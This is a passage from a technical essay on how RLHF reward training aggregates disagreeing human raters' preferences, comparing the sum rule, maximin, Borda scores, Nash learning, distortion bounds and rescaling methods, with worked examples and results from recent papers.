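Morreau and Weymark therefore attach a scale to each set of utilities and apply the invariance axiom only to changes of scale. This makes the axiom much weaker, because we can pick any anonymous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto for one scale and use the axiom to translate it to the others. As a result, unit comparability no longer singles out the sum rule, and Arrow's conclusion that there must be a dictator no longer follows.

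Nebel goes further and replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for. A rule could first count how many people are above some special level and use leximin only to break ties. This rule needs only an order of levels, just as a collector can select rocks above a certain hardness even if hardness is only a ranking. Yet it violates the invariance axiom for level comparability. Similarly, a rule could divide each person's gains by a fixed gain for that person and add up the ratios. This avoids dictatorship without comparing well-being between people.

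The obvious complaint is that the special levels and fixed gains are arbitrary. Nebel grants that a theory without them is simpler, and considers the objection that we could never detect a shift in everyone's well-being that preserved all comparisons of it. If a ranking depended on such a shift, we might not be able to know which ranking was correct. Nebel answers that moral truths needn't be knowable, and that our judgments about particular cases might help locate the special levels.

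A philosopher can give that answer, but it is of little use to a developer, whose rule has to run on data. If two utility profiles would lead raters to give exactly the same judgments, any procedure based on those judgments will treat the profiles alike. Comparisons never reveal a rater's offset, for instance, so a procedure that uses only comparisons is unaffected by offsets. Such a procedure can still use a special level or a common scale, but the developer has to supply it. If the developer wants the scale to come from the data, independence is the axiom the rule is most likely to violate. In Peitler and Schlag's first rule, for example, each rater's best and worst available responses set the scale. No rater becomes a dictator, but adding a response that one rater hates can reverse the ranking of A and B.

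## What pooled comparisons reveal about raters' utilities

In ordinary reward training, the developer pools everyone's comparisons and discards the raters' identities. Even with unlimited data, training can recover only how often each response beats each other response across the whole group. These win rates aren't enough to follow either the sum rule or the maximin rule.

### The fit ranks responses by Borda score

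Take one prompt, and suppose each rater $i$ follows the Bradley-Terry model with utilities $u_i$. The chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers $y$ to $z$ is

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma\big(u_i(y) - u_i(z)\big)$$

Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. The Borda score of $y$ is its chance of beating a response drawn from $\mu$, where a comparison of $y$ with itself counts as half a win:

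$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

If the reward model can assign any score to each response, the fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which studies what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

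The proof takes a few lines. With unlimited data, the logistic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

If we differentiate with respect to $r(y)$, each comparison of $y$ with some $z$ contributes the predicted chance that $y$ wins minus the actual chance. At the minimum these contributions cancel, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

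Now define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$. This is the same function for every response, and it is strictly increasing because $\sigma$ is. The equation says that $f(r(y)) = \text{Borda}(y)$, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda score. (Real reward models can't score every response independently, and this can break even the guarantees that the Borda score does provide, such as respecting unanimous preferences.)

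In the original running example, the pooled fit and the sum rule both pick A. Suppose instead that rater 3 detests A and gives it a utility of $-5$ rather than 1. If the developer compares the three responses equally often, the scores are as follows.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total | Lowest | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | −5 | 12 | −5 | 0.58 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.43 |
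| C | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 0.50 |

The sum rule now picks C and maximin still picks B, but the pooled fit picks A. A random rater prefers A to B about 64% of the time and to C about 59% of the time. These figures would barely change if rater 3 hated A more, since rater 3 already almost never chooses it.

The Borda score also depends on which responses the developer compares. Suppose three of five raters always pick $y$ over $y'$ and the other two always pick $y'$, so $y$ has the higher score. Now add $z$, a weaker version of $y'$ that all five raters rank below $y'$. The first three rank $z$ last, and the other two prefer it to $y$. With all three responses in the pool, $y$ scores 0.57 and $y'$ scores 0.63, so their order flips even though no rater changed their mind about the two. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which both the sum rule and maximin satisfy. Halpern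 and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are especially common among generated responses. They describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones in the pool, though the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

Sometimes no reward fits the win rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, each two-thirds of the time. Three raters can produce this pattern even if each ranks the responses consistently. A win rate of two-thirds requires a reward gap of $\log 2$, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to $3\log 2$, but for any three fixed rewards they add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

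### A weak majority against a strong minority

With only two responses, there are no cycles or duplicates to worry about, and the pooled fit can still disagree with the sum rule. Suppose 70% of raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ by 1 unit, and 30% prefer $y'$ by 4 units. The pooled preference for $y$ is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.512 + 0.005 \approx 0.52$$

so the fitted reward puts $y$ ahead, by about 0.07. But the average utility difference is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$, so the sum rule picks $y'$. Maximin can't choose from this information, because it needs levels as well as differences.

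The problem here comes from the logistic function. A rater who is indifferent picks $y$ half the time. A preference of 1 unit moves that chance by 23 percentage points, and a preference of 4 units moves it by 48. A preference four times as strong therefore has only about twice the influence, and no preference can move the chance by more than 50 points. Aouad and colleagues use a similar example to show that the welfare loss has no limit. If the 70% keep their 1-unit preference, the fit still ranks $y$ first however strong the minority's preference becomes.

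Aouad and colleagues also derive a more general version for utilities that are linear in features of the responses. If $\theta_i$ is rater $i$'s vector of feature weights and the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the $\theta_i$. Each rater's weight is the average variance of that rater's choices, so raters who choose decisively get less weight. For very strong preferences, the weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of $\theta_i$, so the product of the two levels off at a constant. Very decisive raters therefore still influence the fit, but their influence stops growing as their preferences get stronger. The paper overstates this result when it says that the fit ignores these raters in the limit.

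A hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows who might lose out when feedback is pooled. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its users, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but a few never find out how they could afford college.

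Assuming linear utilities and Bradley-Terry raters, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examined in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* how total utility would change if the developer gave slightly more weight to one source, meaning one rater's answers to one comparison. At the reward-training optimum, these effects average to zero across the training data. The weighting maximises total utility only if every individual effect is zero, which an average of zero does not guarantee.

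The first condition is very weak. Raising every source's weight by the same proportion doesn't change the mix of data, so the effects would average to zero for any measure of success, even one unrelated to the raters. In the 70/30 case, extra weight on the minority's comparisons raises total utility, extra weight on the majority's lowers it, and the two effects cancel out on average. The condition can therefore hold even when large and obvious improvements are possible.

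Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the fitted model gives each rater the same expected utility as drawing a rater at random for every comparison and following that rater's choice, provided the comparisons in training and in use have the same distribution. This result applies to a model that picks between two responses with the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities, so in our case it would pick $y$ 52% of the time. Training a policy on the reward then widens $y$'s lead. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 0.07-point gap in reward roughly doubles the odds of $y$.

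### Why no better use of win rates would help

No method can recover the sum from these win rates alone, as the 70/30 case proves. In a second population, where every rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ by the same 0.07 units (more exactly, 0.0686), a random rater also picks $y$ 51.7% of the time. The two populations produce identical data however many comparisons the developer collects, yet the sum rule should pick $y'$ in the 70/30 population and $y$ in the second.

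Halpern and colleagues note that the same construction works for any link function, the function that turns utility differences into choice probabilities, unless it is linear. If a difference of $d$ moved a rater's chance of picking $y$ by exactly $cd$, then averaging the chances would average the differences too:

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} = c \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(u_i(y) - u_i(y')\big)$$

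If the probability that a rater prefers one response to another were a linear function of the difference in their utilities, the response with the higher pooled win rate would also have the higher total utility. But a linear link can hold only over a limited range, since probabilities stop at 0 and 1, and developers don't model raters this way in practice. They could avoid the problem by collecting numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on utilities recovers their average even when the rater's identity is hidden, although that average is meaningful only if the raters' numbers share a scale.

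A developer who has only pooled comparisons can either assume something about how raters disagree or accept some loss of utility and try to limit it.

### When disagreement is symmetric

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues takes the first approach. It assumes that raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. That is, if $\epsilon_i(y)$ is the amount by which rater $i$'s utility for $y$ exceeds the average, reversing the sign of all the deviations at once must leave their distribution in the population unchanged.

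Under this assumption, the response that wins more than half of the pooled comparisons is always the one with the higher average utility. To see why, let $t$ be the difference in average utility between $y$ and $y'$, so that

$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma\big(t + \epsilon_i(y) - \epsilon_i(y')\big)\big]$$

When $t = 0$, the right-hand side is one half by symmetry, because for every rater who leans one way, another leans the other way by the same amount. It increases with $t$, so it is above one half exactly when $t$ is positive.

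The size of the win rate is still misleading because it depends on how much the raters disagree about that particular pair, so the sign estimator ignores it. The new loss counts only whether the model ranks the winning response higher, whereas the logistic loss penalises the model for missing the win rate. Minimising such a loss exactly is computationally hard in general, so the researchers use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

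The researchers tested the estimator on 200 simulated raters, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of those answers, estimated how likely each simulated rater was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear utility function to each simulated rater and treated the average of these functions as the truth.

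With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the fitted reward direction and the true average was 63° with the usual loss and 41° with the sign estimator. The fitted reward disagreed with the true average on 11.6% of pairs with the usual loss and 8.2% with the sign estimator, a 29% reduction, though parts of the paper give it as 40%. When the variance of the raters' utilities was multiplied by twelve, which makes deviations from the average about 3.5 times as large, the disagreement rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts raters into groups and fits a reward to each, even though that method uses information about who made each comparison.

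The simulated raters didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the estimator apparently tolerates some violation of it. But the raters disagreed fairly mildly, with choice probabilities that differed by 10 percentage points on average between two raters. A language model also supplied all their opinions. I expect the estimator to do worse with real raters who hold strong minority views.

In the 70/30 population, the deviations are far from symmetric: $+1.5$ for the majority and $-3.5$ for the minority. The sign estimator picks $y$ in this case, as the usual fit does.

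### How much utility the sum rule can lose

The other approach makes no assumption about how raters disagree and measures how bad the result can get. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does this with an idea from voting theory. In its model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and rater $i$ prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_i(y) - u_i(z)))$. The inverse temperature $\eta$ sets how reliably raters pick the response they like better. (The paper writes it as $\beta$, which here already stands for the drift penalty.) At $\eta = 5$, a rater choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

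The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A method with a distortion of 1 always matches the sum rule, while one with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of the achievable utility.

If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

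$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many responses. This is 1.08 at $\eta = 1$, 2.5 at $\eta = 5$ and 5.0 at $\eta = 10$. It may seem odd that more reliable raters make things worse. But as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain, raters who always pick their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. The occasional mistakes are what carry information about intensity.

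The proof uses a population much like the 70/30 one. A small share $s$ of raters get 1 from a special response $a$ and 0 from everything else. The rest get 0 from $a$ and a tiny utility $\varepsilon$ from every other response. We choose $s$ so that $a$ wins exactly half of its comparisons, which requires

$$s\big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) = (1-s)\big(\sigma(\eta\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) \approx (1-s)\,\frac{\eta\varepsilon}{4}$$

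The approximation holds because the slope of $\sigma$ at zero is $\tfrac14$. Every pair of responses now splits 50-50, so a method can only guess which response is special. The average utility is $s$ for $a$ and $(1-s)\varepsilon$ for each of the others, and rearranging the equation shows that the ratio of these averages is the bound above.

Ordinary reward training does worse than this bound. Without a limit on drift, its distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, and at most the square of the bound. With a limit on drift, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, but the reference policy almost never writes $c$, so the trained policy can effectively choose only between $a$ and $b$. Most raters have utilities of $1/\eta$ for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 1 for $c$. A tiny minority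 has a utility of 1 for $b$ and 0 for the others. Both $a$ and $b$ nearly always lose to $c$, but the minority's votes make $b$ lose slightly less often. With $\eta = 10$ and a minority of about one rater in 5,500, the fitted reward can rank $b$ above $a$ even though $a$ has about 550 times the average utility.

These are worst cases, and typical losses should be much smaller. The 70/30 population, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, has $\eta = 4$. If each rater's less preferred response is worth 0, then $y$ averages 0.175 and $y'$ averages 0.3, so the ratio is 1.7, below the bound of 2.1. The ratio also depends on where we set each rater's zero. If we add 0.75 to the majority's utilities for both responses, nobody's choices change and the sum rule still picks $y'$, but the ratio falls to 1.2. Measuring distortion therefore requires more than unit comparability, which is enough for the sum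 rule.

### Nash learning takes its minimum over policies

One method does achieve the best possible distortion. Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and looks for a policy that holds up well against every rival policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to a response from $\pi'$. For a single prompt without a drift penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other in pooled comparisons, the policy always produces it. In the three-way cycle from earlier, the policy produces each response a third of the time.

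The Nash learning formula resembles maximin but takes its minimum over rival policies rather than raters. The raters enter only through $P$, which has already averaged them. In the version of the running example where rater 3 detests A, A still beats both B and C, so Nash learning chooses A every time and leaves rater 3 with $-5$, while the maximin rule would choose B. Nash learning also departs from the sum rule, since it picks $y$ in the 70/30 case.

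What the minimum over rivals does provide is a guarantee about the total. Write $L = \tfrac14$ for the slope of $\sigma$ at zero and $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12)/\eta$ for its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Because the curve flattens as it rises, Gölz and colleagues can bound any pooled win rate by a straight-line expression in the average utilities $\bar{u}$:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\leq\; \eta\,\big(L\,\bar{u}(\pi) - \ell\,\bar{u}(\pi')\big)$$

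The game between the two policies is symmetric, so the Nash policy $\pi$ wins at least half the time against any rival within the same drift limit, including $\pi^*$, the policy with the highest average utility. Setting $\pi' = \pi^*$ therefore makes the left-hand side at least zero, which gives $\bar{u}(\pi^*)/\bar{u}(\pi) \leq L/\ell$. The value $L/\ell$ equals the lower bound for any method.

The guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a particular group can do much worse. Brodkey and colleagues extend it to every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap, by letting the model give different answers to different users. Each group then gets the same bound relative to the best single policy for that group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, their method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08,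 compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method's aim is closer to protecting the worst-off, but it still averages utilities within each group, and it works only if the developer knows which groups a user belongs to.

### One comparison per rater or two

The maximin rule faces a further obstacle. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which $y$ is worth 2 to every rater, while $y'$ is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. The totals are the same, so the sum rule ranks the two equally, but maximin and the rule that multiplies utilities both rank $y$ higher.

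With one comparison per rater, the pooled win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The pooled preference rate would also be one half if the two responses swapped places, or if every rater were indifferent between them. A developer who sees an even split therefore can't tell whether the raters are all indifferent or all care which response is chosen.

A second comparison from each rater shows whether that person leans the same way twice. If we ask each rater about $y$ and $y'$ twice and the answers are independent, indifferent raters repeat their first answer 50% of the time, and raters with a 1-unit preference do so $\sigma(1)^2 + \sigma(-1)^2 \approx 61\%$ of the time. The repeat rate also separates the 70/30 population, where it is 71%, from the population in which everyone prefers $y$ by 0.07 units, where it is 50%. Raters may remember their first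 answer, so it is safer to ask about two related pairs.

Halpern and colleagues report results by two research teams, one for Bradley-Terry raters and one for raters who always choose their favourite. Both teams assume that utilities are linear in known features of the responses, with weights that differ between raters. Even with this assumption, one comparison per rater isn't enough for egalitarian rules. Under further conditions, two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights in the population, and the developer can then apply any rule to it. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can do something similar, and the time a rater takes to answer may also carry information about the intensity of their preference.

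The developer also needs a rule that exploits the extra information. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound holds however many comparisons each rater makes, provided the rule rarely chooses a response that loses all its pooled head-to-head comparisons. The Borda rule and Nash learning are both such rules. The sum rule sometimes requires choosing a response that loses them all, as with $y'$ in the 70/30 case.

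For maximin, the linearity assumption supplies information that no number of comparisons could provide. Suppose $y'$ differs from $y$ only in mentioning prayer, which adds 1 for half the raters and subtracts 1 for the others. Two comparisons per rater can reveal this split. To conclude that $y$ is the response worth 2 to everyone, the developer must also assume that all raters value a reply without prayer equally. Without that assumption, $y'$ could be worth 2 to everyone while raters disagree about the value of $y$, and every rater would still make the same choices with the same probabilities.

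## Putting individual raters' scores on a common scale

Pooling discards information that both rules require, so suppose the developer instead fits a separate utility function to each rater. With enough answers from everyone, the result looks like the table in the running example, with one column per rater. But the developer can't tell from the raters' choices whether the columns share a unit or a zero.

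### What one rater's comparisons identify

Some people answer more steadily than others. We can add this to the Bradley-Terry model by giving each rater a noise level $s_i$:

$$P_i(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{u_i(x,y) - u_i(x,z)}{s_i}\right)$$

A rater with a low noise level nearly always picks the response they like better, and a rater with a high one often picks the other. Taking the log odds of both sides gives

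$$\log\frac{P_i(y \succ z \mid x)}{P_i(z \succ y \mid x)} = \frac{u_i(x,y) - u_i(x,z)}{s_i}$$

With unlimited data, the developer learns the left-hand side for every pair of responses and nothing else. Any utilities that give the same right-hand side fit equally well, so the fitted utility is

$$\hat{u}_i(x,y) = \frac{u_i(x,y)}{s_i} + c_i(x)$$

where $c_i(x)$ is an unknown offset. It can differ from prompt to prompt because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong preferences are, notes the same limit and adds that utilities are comparable only between items that comparisons connect. A neural network will still output some level for every prompt, but that level doesn't come from the comparisons.

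A rater's offset can change maximin's choice but not the sum rule's. In the running example, an offset of more than 2 for rater 3 moves maximin's choice away from B. Rater 3 would make the same comparisons whatever the offset, so maximin's choice depends on where the fitting procedure happens to put the zero. Applying maximin to the whole policy leaves only one unknown per rater, the average offset, but that can still change who counts as worst off.

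Adding up fitted utilities implicitly weights each rater by $1/s_i$, where $s_i$ is the rater's noise level, so the sum rule gives steadier raters more influence. If rater 3's noise level is half that of raters 1 and 2, rater 3's utilities count double. This exceeds the factor of 1.75 needed to switch the sum rule from A to B, so B wins even though nobody's underlying utilities have changed.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the noise represents. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring everyone's pleasure in just-noticeable increments (Karni and Weymark, 2024, *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*). On that view, a rater who notices finer differences has more at stake, and $1/s_i$ is the right conversion. But a rater can also be steady because they read carefully or have judged many similar responses, and neither seems a good reason to give them more influence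 over the reply to the grieving user.

A Bradley-Terry model has no finite fit for a rater whose choices are perfectly consistent. A finite fit exists only if chains of wins connect every response to every other, in both directions. If a rater's favourite never loses, the fitted gap between it and the other responses grows without limit until the developer caps it, and the cap then determines that rater's weight.

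One could instead treat a rater's inconsistent choices as partly error. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with some probability and otherwise picks at random. That model gives all raters the same utilities, but we could apply the idea to raters with different utilities. A rater who picks $y$ over $z$ 73% of the time might have a 1-unit preference, or a 3.2-unit preference and a habit of answering at random half the time. A single pair can't distinguish these cases, but many pairs could, because the careless rater has at most a 75% chance of picking the preferred response, however strong the preference. This relies on the assumed form of the carelessness.

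The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that preference orders on individual prompts can't show which of two policies a person prefers. If the first policy is better on one prompt and the second is better on another, two people can give identical comparisons on both prompts but prefer different policies because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Choice frequencies help only if the rater is equally noisy on both prompts. Someone who judges formatting confidently and medical advice hesitantly would seem to care more about formatting.

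Developers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) explicitly sets the spread of utilities by assumption and treats the differences between evaluators as part of shared noise terms. This is reasonable for estimating one quality that everyone is trying to judge, but it assumes away the differences that matter for comparing people.

### Why a shared 0 to 100 scale isn't enough

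A numerical score of 70 has both a level and a distance from 60, but people use the same scale differently, so neither may be comparable between raters. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examined the then-standard practice of ranking text generators by their average rating. In one of their examples, one annotator scores everything between 0 and 10 and another scores everything between 90 and 100.

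The 90-point offset does serious harm under maximin, because the first annotator is always the worst off and the second annotator's scores never affect the choice. It does less harm under the sum rule than Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest. If both annotators score every response, the offset cancels, and neither annotator has a wider range that would give their scores more weight. The sum becomes unreliable when the ranges differ in width, or when different people score different responses and a generous rater happens to get the bad ones.

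Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend a 2003 result by Craig Boutilier to show that the scores would be comparable if all raters agreed on which outcomes are best and worst and gave those two outcomes the same two values. Translation might meet this condition, because a developer can show every rater a correct and an incorrect version. The reply to the grieving user can't, because A is rater 1's favourite and rater 3's least favourite.

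Coarse scales add another error. Suppose a rater has utilities from 0 to 5 and rounds them up to whole numbers. One model always writes responses worth 3.0, which earn a 3. Another writes responses worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, which earn a 3 and a 4. The second model has a higher average rating than the first, 3.5 against 3, but a lower average utility, 2.6 against 3.0.

How much do raters differ in practice? Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured this on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored replies from language models out of 100. Raj first trained a single reward model on everyone's preferences, then related each rater's scores to its output $r(y)$ by a straight line:

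$$\text{score}_i(y) = \alpha_i\, r(y) + \beta_i + \text{error}$$

The slope $\alpha_i$ is how many points rater $i$ adds for each unit of reward, and the offset $\beta_i$ is how generous the rater is overall. Some raters gave only six scores, so lines fitted to their scores alone are unreliable. Raj therefore pulls each estimate towards the population average, giving the rater's own estimate a weight of $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V_i)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across raters and $V_i$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate.

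Using data from 1,394 raters, Raj fitted the lines to part of each person's ratings and predicted the rest. A single line for everyone had a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.58% lower than with the single line. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Much of the gain therefore comes from knowing that some people give higher scores than others, and the offset adjustment helps even if we shuffle the rewards. The predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters.

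These results show that rating habits differ and persist, but they don't put welfare on a common scale. Raj's target is each rater's own future score. If rater 1's offset is 20 points above rater 3's, rater 1 may be better off under every response or may just give high marks more freely, and both explanations predict the same scores. Slopes are just as ambiguous. A developer who thinks a steep slope is a rating habit should divide by it before adding up the scores, but one who thinks it reflects strong feelings should not.

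The model also leaves out the disagreement that the two rules are meant to resolve. All but one of the 1,394 slopes are positive, and a positive slope preserves the order of the rewards. As Raj points out, calibration therefore can't improve the accuracy of predicted comparisons, which was 68.34% with or without it. If every slope is positive, the sum rule and maximin also both pick the response with the highest shared reward, because the total and the lowest of the calibrated scores both rise with $r(y)$. To represent raters 1 and 3, who rank A, B and C in opposite orders, the developer needs a different utility function for each.

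A more basic objection is that some scores may not measure a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

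Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion from people who form one on the spot, depending on what they notice. A rater who gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both scores then contain some information, unlike the scores for "Hello". Maximin is especially sensitive to uninformative scores, because an arbitrary 10 for a greeting can make that rater the worst off and determine the choice.

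Giving erratic raters less weight isn't neutral either. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a rater who gives every prompt 100 can't be inconsistent. Still, if comparisons of harm follow the same pattern, the hidden weight $1/s_i$ would favour stricter raters.

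### Three ways to set the scale

A developer who can't measure a common scale can impose one. The simplest method rescales each rater's utilities so that their worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1. Adding up the rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. In the running example, rater 1's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 0 and 0.5, rater 2's become 1, 0 and 0.33, and rater 3's become 0, 1 and 0.5. The sum rule still picks A, with a total of 2. Maximin now picks C, because both A and B give somebody 0. In 2013, Yves Sprumont gave an axiomatic basis for applying leximin to utilities on this scale.

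Karni and Weymark derive relative utilitarianism by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They use probabilities to measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another. A lottery has value $p$ for rater $i$ if it is as good for them as getting their best response with probability $p$ and their worst with probability $1-p$. This value is also the lottery's utility on the 0 to 1 scale. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom requires the social ranking to place two lotteries level if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent.

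The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which gives a weighted sum with positive weights $w_i$. Take any two people $j$ and $k$, and suppose there are two lotteries between which only they have a preference, in opposite directions and with equal strength $d > 0$. Impartiality then requires

$$w_j d - w_k d = 0$$

so $w_j = w_k$. To construct such a pair, Karni and Weymark assume that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. They mix $j$'s pair with $k$'s, and shrink the stronger preference until the strengths match. (The three responses in the running example don't meet this assumption, but a richer set could.) The argument needs no anonymity axiom because it compares people within a single profile.

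The theorem doesn't prove that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to everyone. Karni and Weymark call that a normative judgment, which treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. This judgment is hard to accept for raters on some prompts. A rater who scores three responses 50, 50 and 51 barely cares which is chosen, yet has as much influence as one who scores them 0, 50 and 100.

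The other common rescaling equalises variance. The developer subtracts each rater's average and divides by that rater's standard deviation to get z-scores. This uses all of a rater's scores, so one extreme score matters less than it does with a 0 to 1 range, but near-duplicate responses now affect the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that scores needn't follow a normal distribution. A deeper problem is that raters whose scores are equally spread may not have equally much at stake. This method too amplifies the one-point difference for the rater with scores of 50, 50 and 51.

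Both rescalings violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the model learns to write a response E that mocks religious belief, with utilities of 1, 0 and 3 for raters 1, 2 and 3. E is no rater's favourite, and nobody changes their mind about A, B or C. But the ranges of raters 1 and 2 grow to 8 points each, so their preference for A over B shrinks to 0.5 and 0.375, while rater 3's preference for B over A stays at 1. B therefore overtakes A, even though no sensible rule would choose E. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that an added option can cause such reversals.

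The remaining method measures gains from the reference policy:

$$g_i(x,y) = u_i(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u_i(x,z)\big]$$

The unknown offset appears in both terms and cancels, so comparisons are enough to calculate the gain, apart from the noise level. The developer still has to choose units for the raters. In the table, the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often and never writes E. The table gives the gains in the example's units.

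| Scale | Sum rule | Maximin | Sum rule with E | Maximin with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | A | B | A | B |
| Range from 0 to 1 | A | C | B | B and C tie |
| Equal variance | A | C | B | C |
| Gains from the reference policy | A | C | A | C |

Measuring gains over the reference policy never changes the sum rule's ranking. For maximin, it amounts to assuming that everyone is equally well off under that policy, so a rater whom the current model serves badly gets no extra priority. It also makes maximin favour whatever the model already does. If the reference policy always writes A, then A gives everyone a gain of 0, while B lowers rater 1's score by four points and C lowers it by two, so maximin picks A. Likewise, maximin picks B if the policy always writes B, and C if it always writes C. Independence still holds when new responses are added as long as the reference policy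 stays fixed, but it fails if the developer updates that policy between rounds of training.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a similar baseline, measuring each person's gain over a random choice between two responses. They tested several methods on 2,387 raters from Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. Maximising total welfare and ordinary reward training both left some people worse off than random choice would. A baseline therefore lets a developer identify who loses from a policy without comparing welfare levels between people.

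We can also infer the scale from judgments about fairness. Suppose a panel ranks many policies by how well they treat the raters. If the panel uses a weighted sum, its rankings can't separate a rater's weight from the rater's unit, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the rankings unchanged. Mononen proves in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that this ambiguity disappears under maximin, or under any mixture of the average and the minimum that gives the minimum some weight, provided the available lotteries are varied enough. Under these rules, the panel's trade-offs change when a different rater becomes the worst off, which shows where the panel considers two raters equally well off. The resulting scale reflects the panel's opinion, and the method works only if the panel's judgments are consistent enough to imply a scale.

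### When raters answer strategically

The methods above assume honest answers. An and Du point out that raters may answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. A paid crowdworker may have little reason to do so, but users and campaigners often care what a model says.

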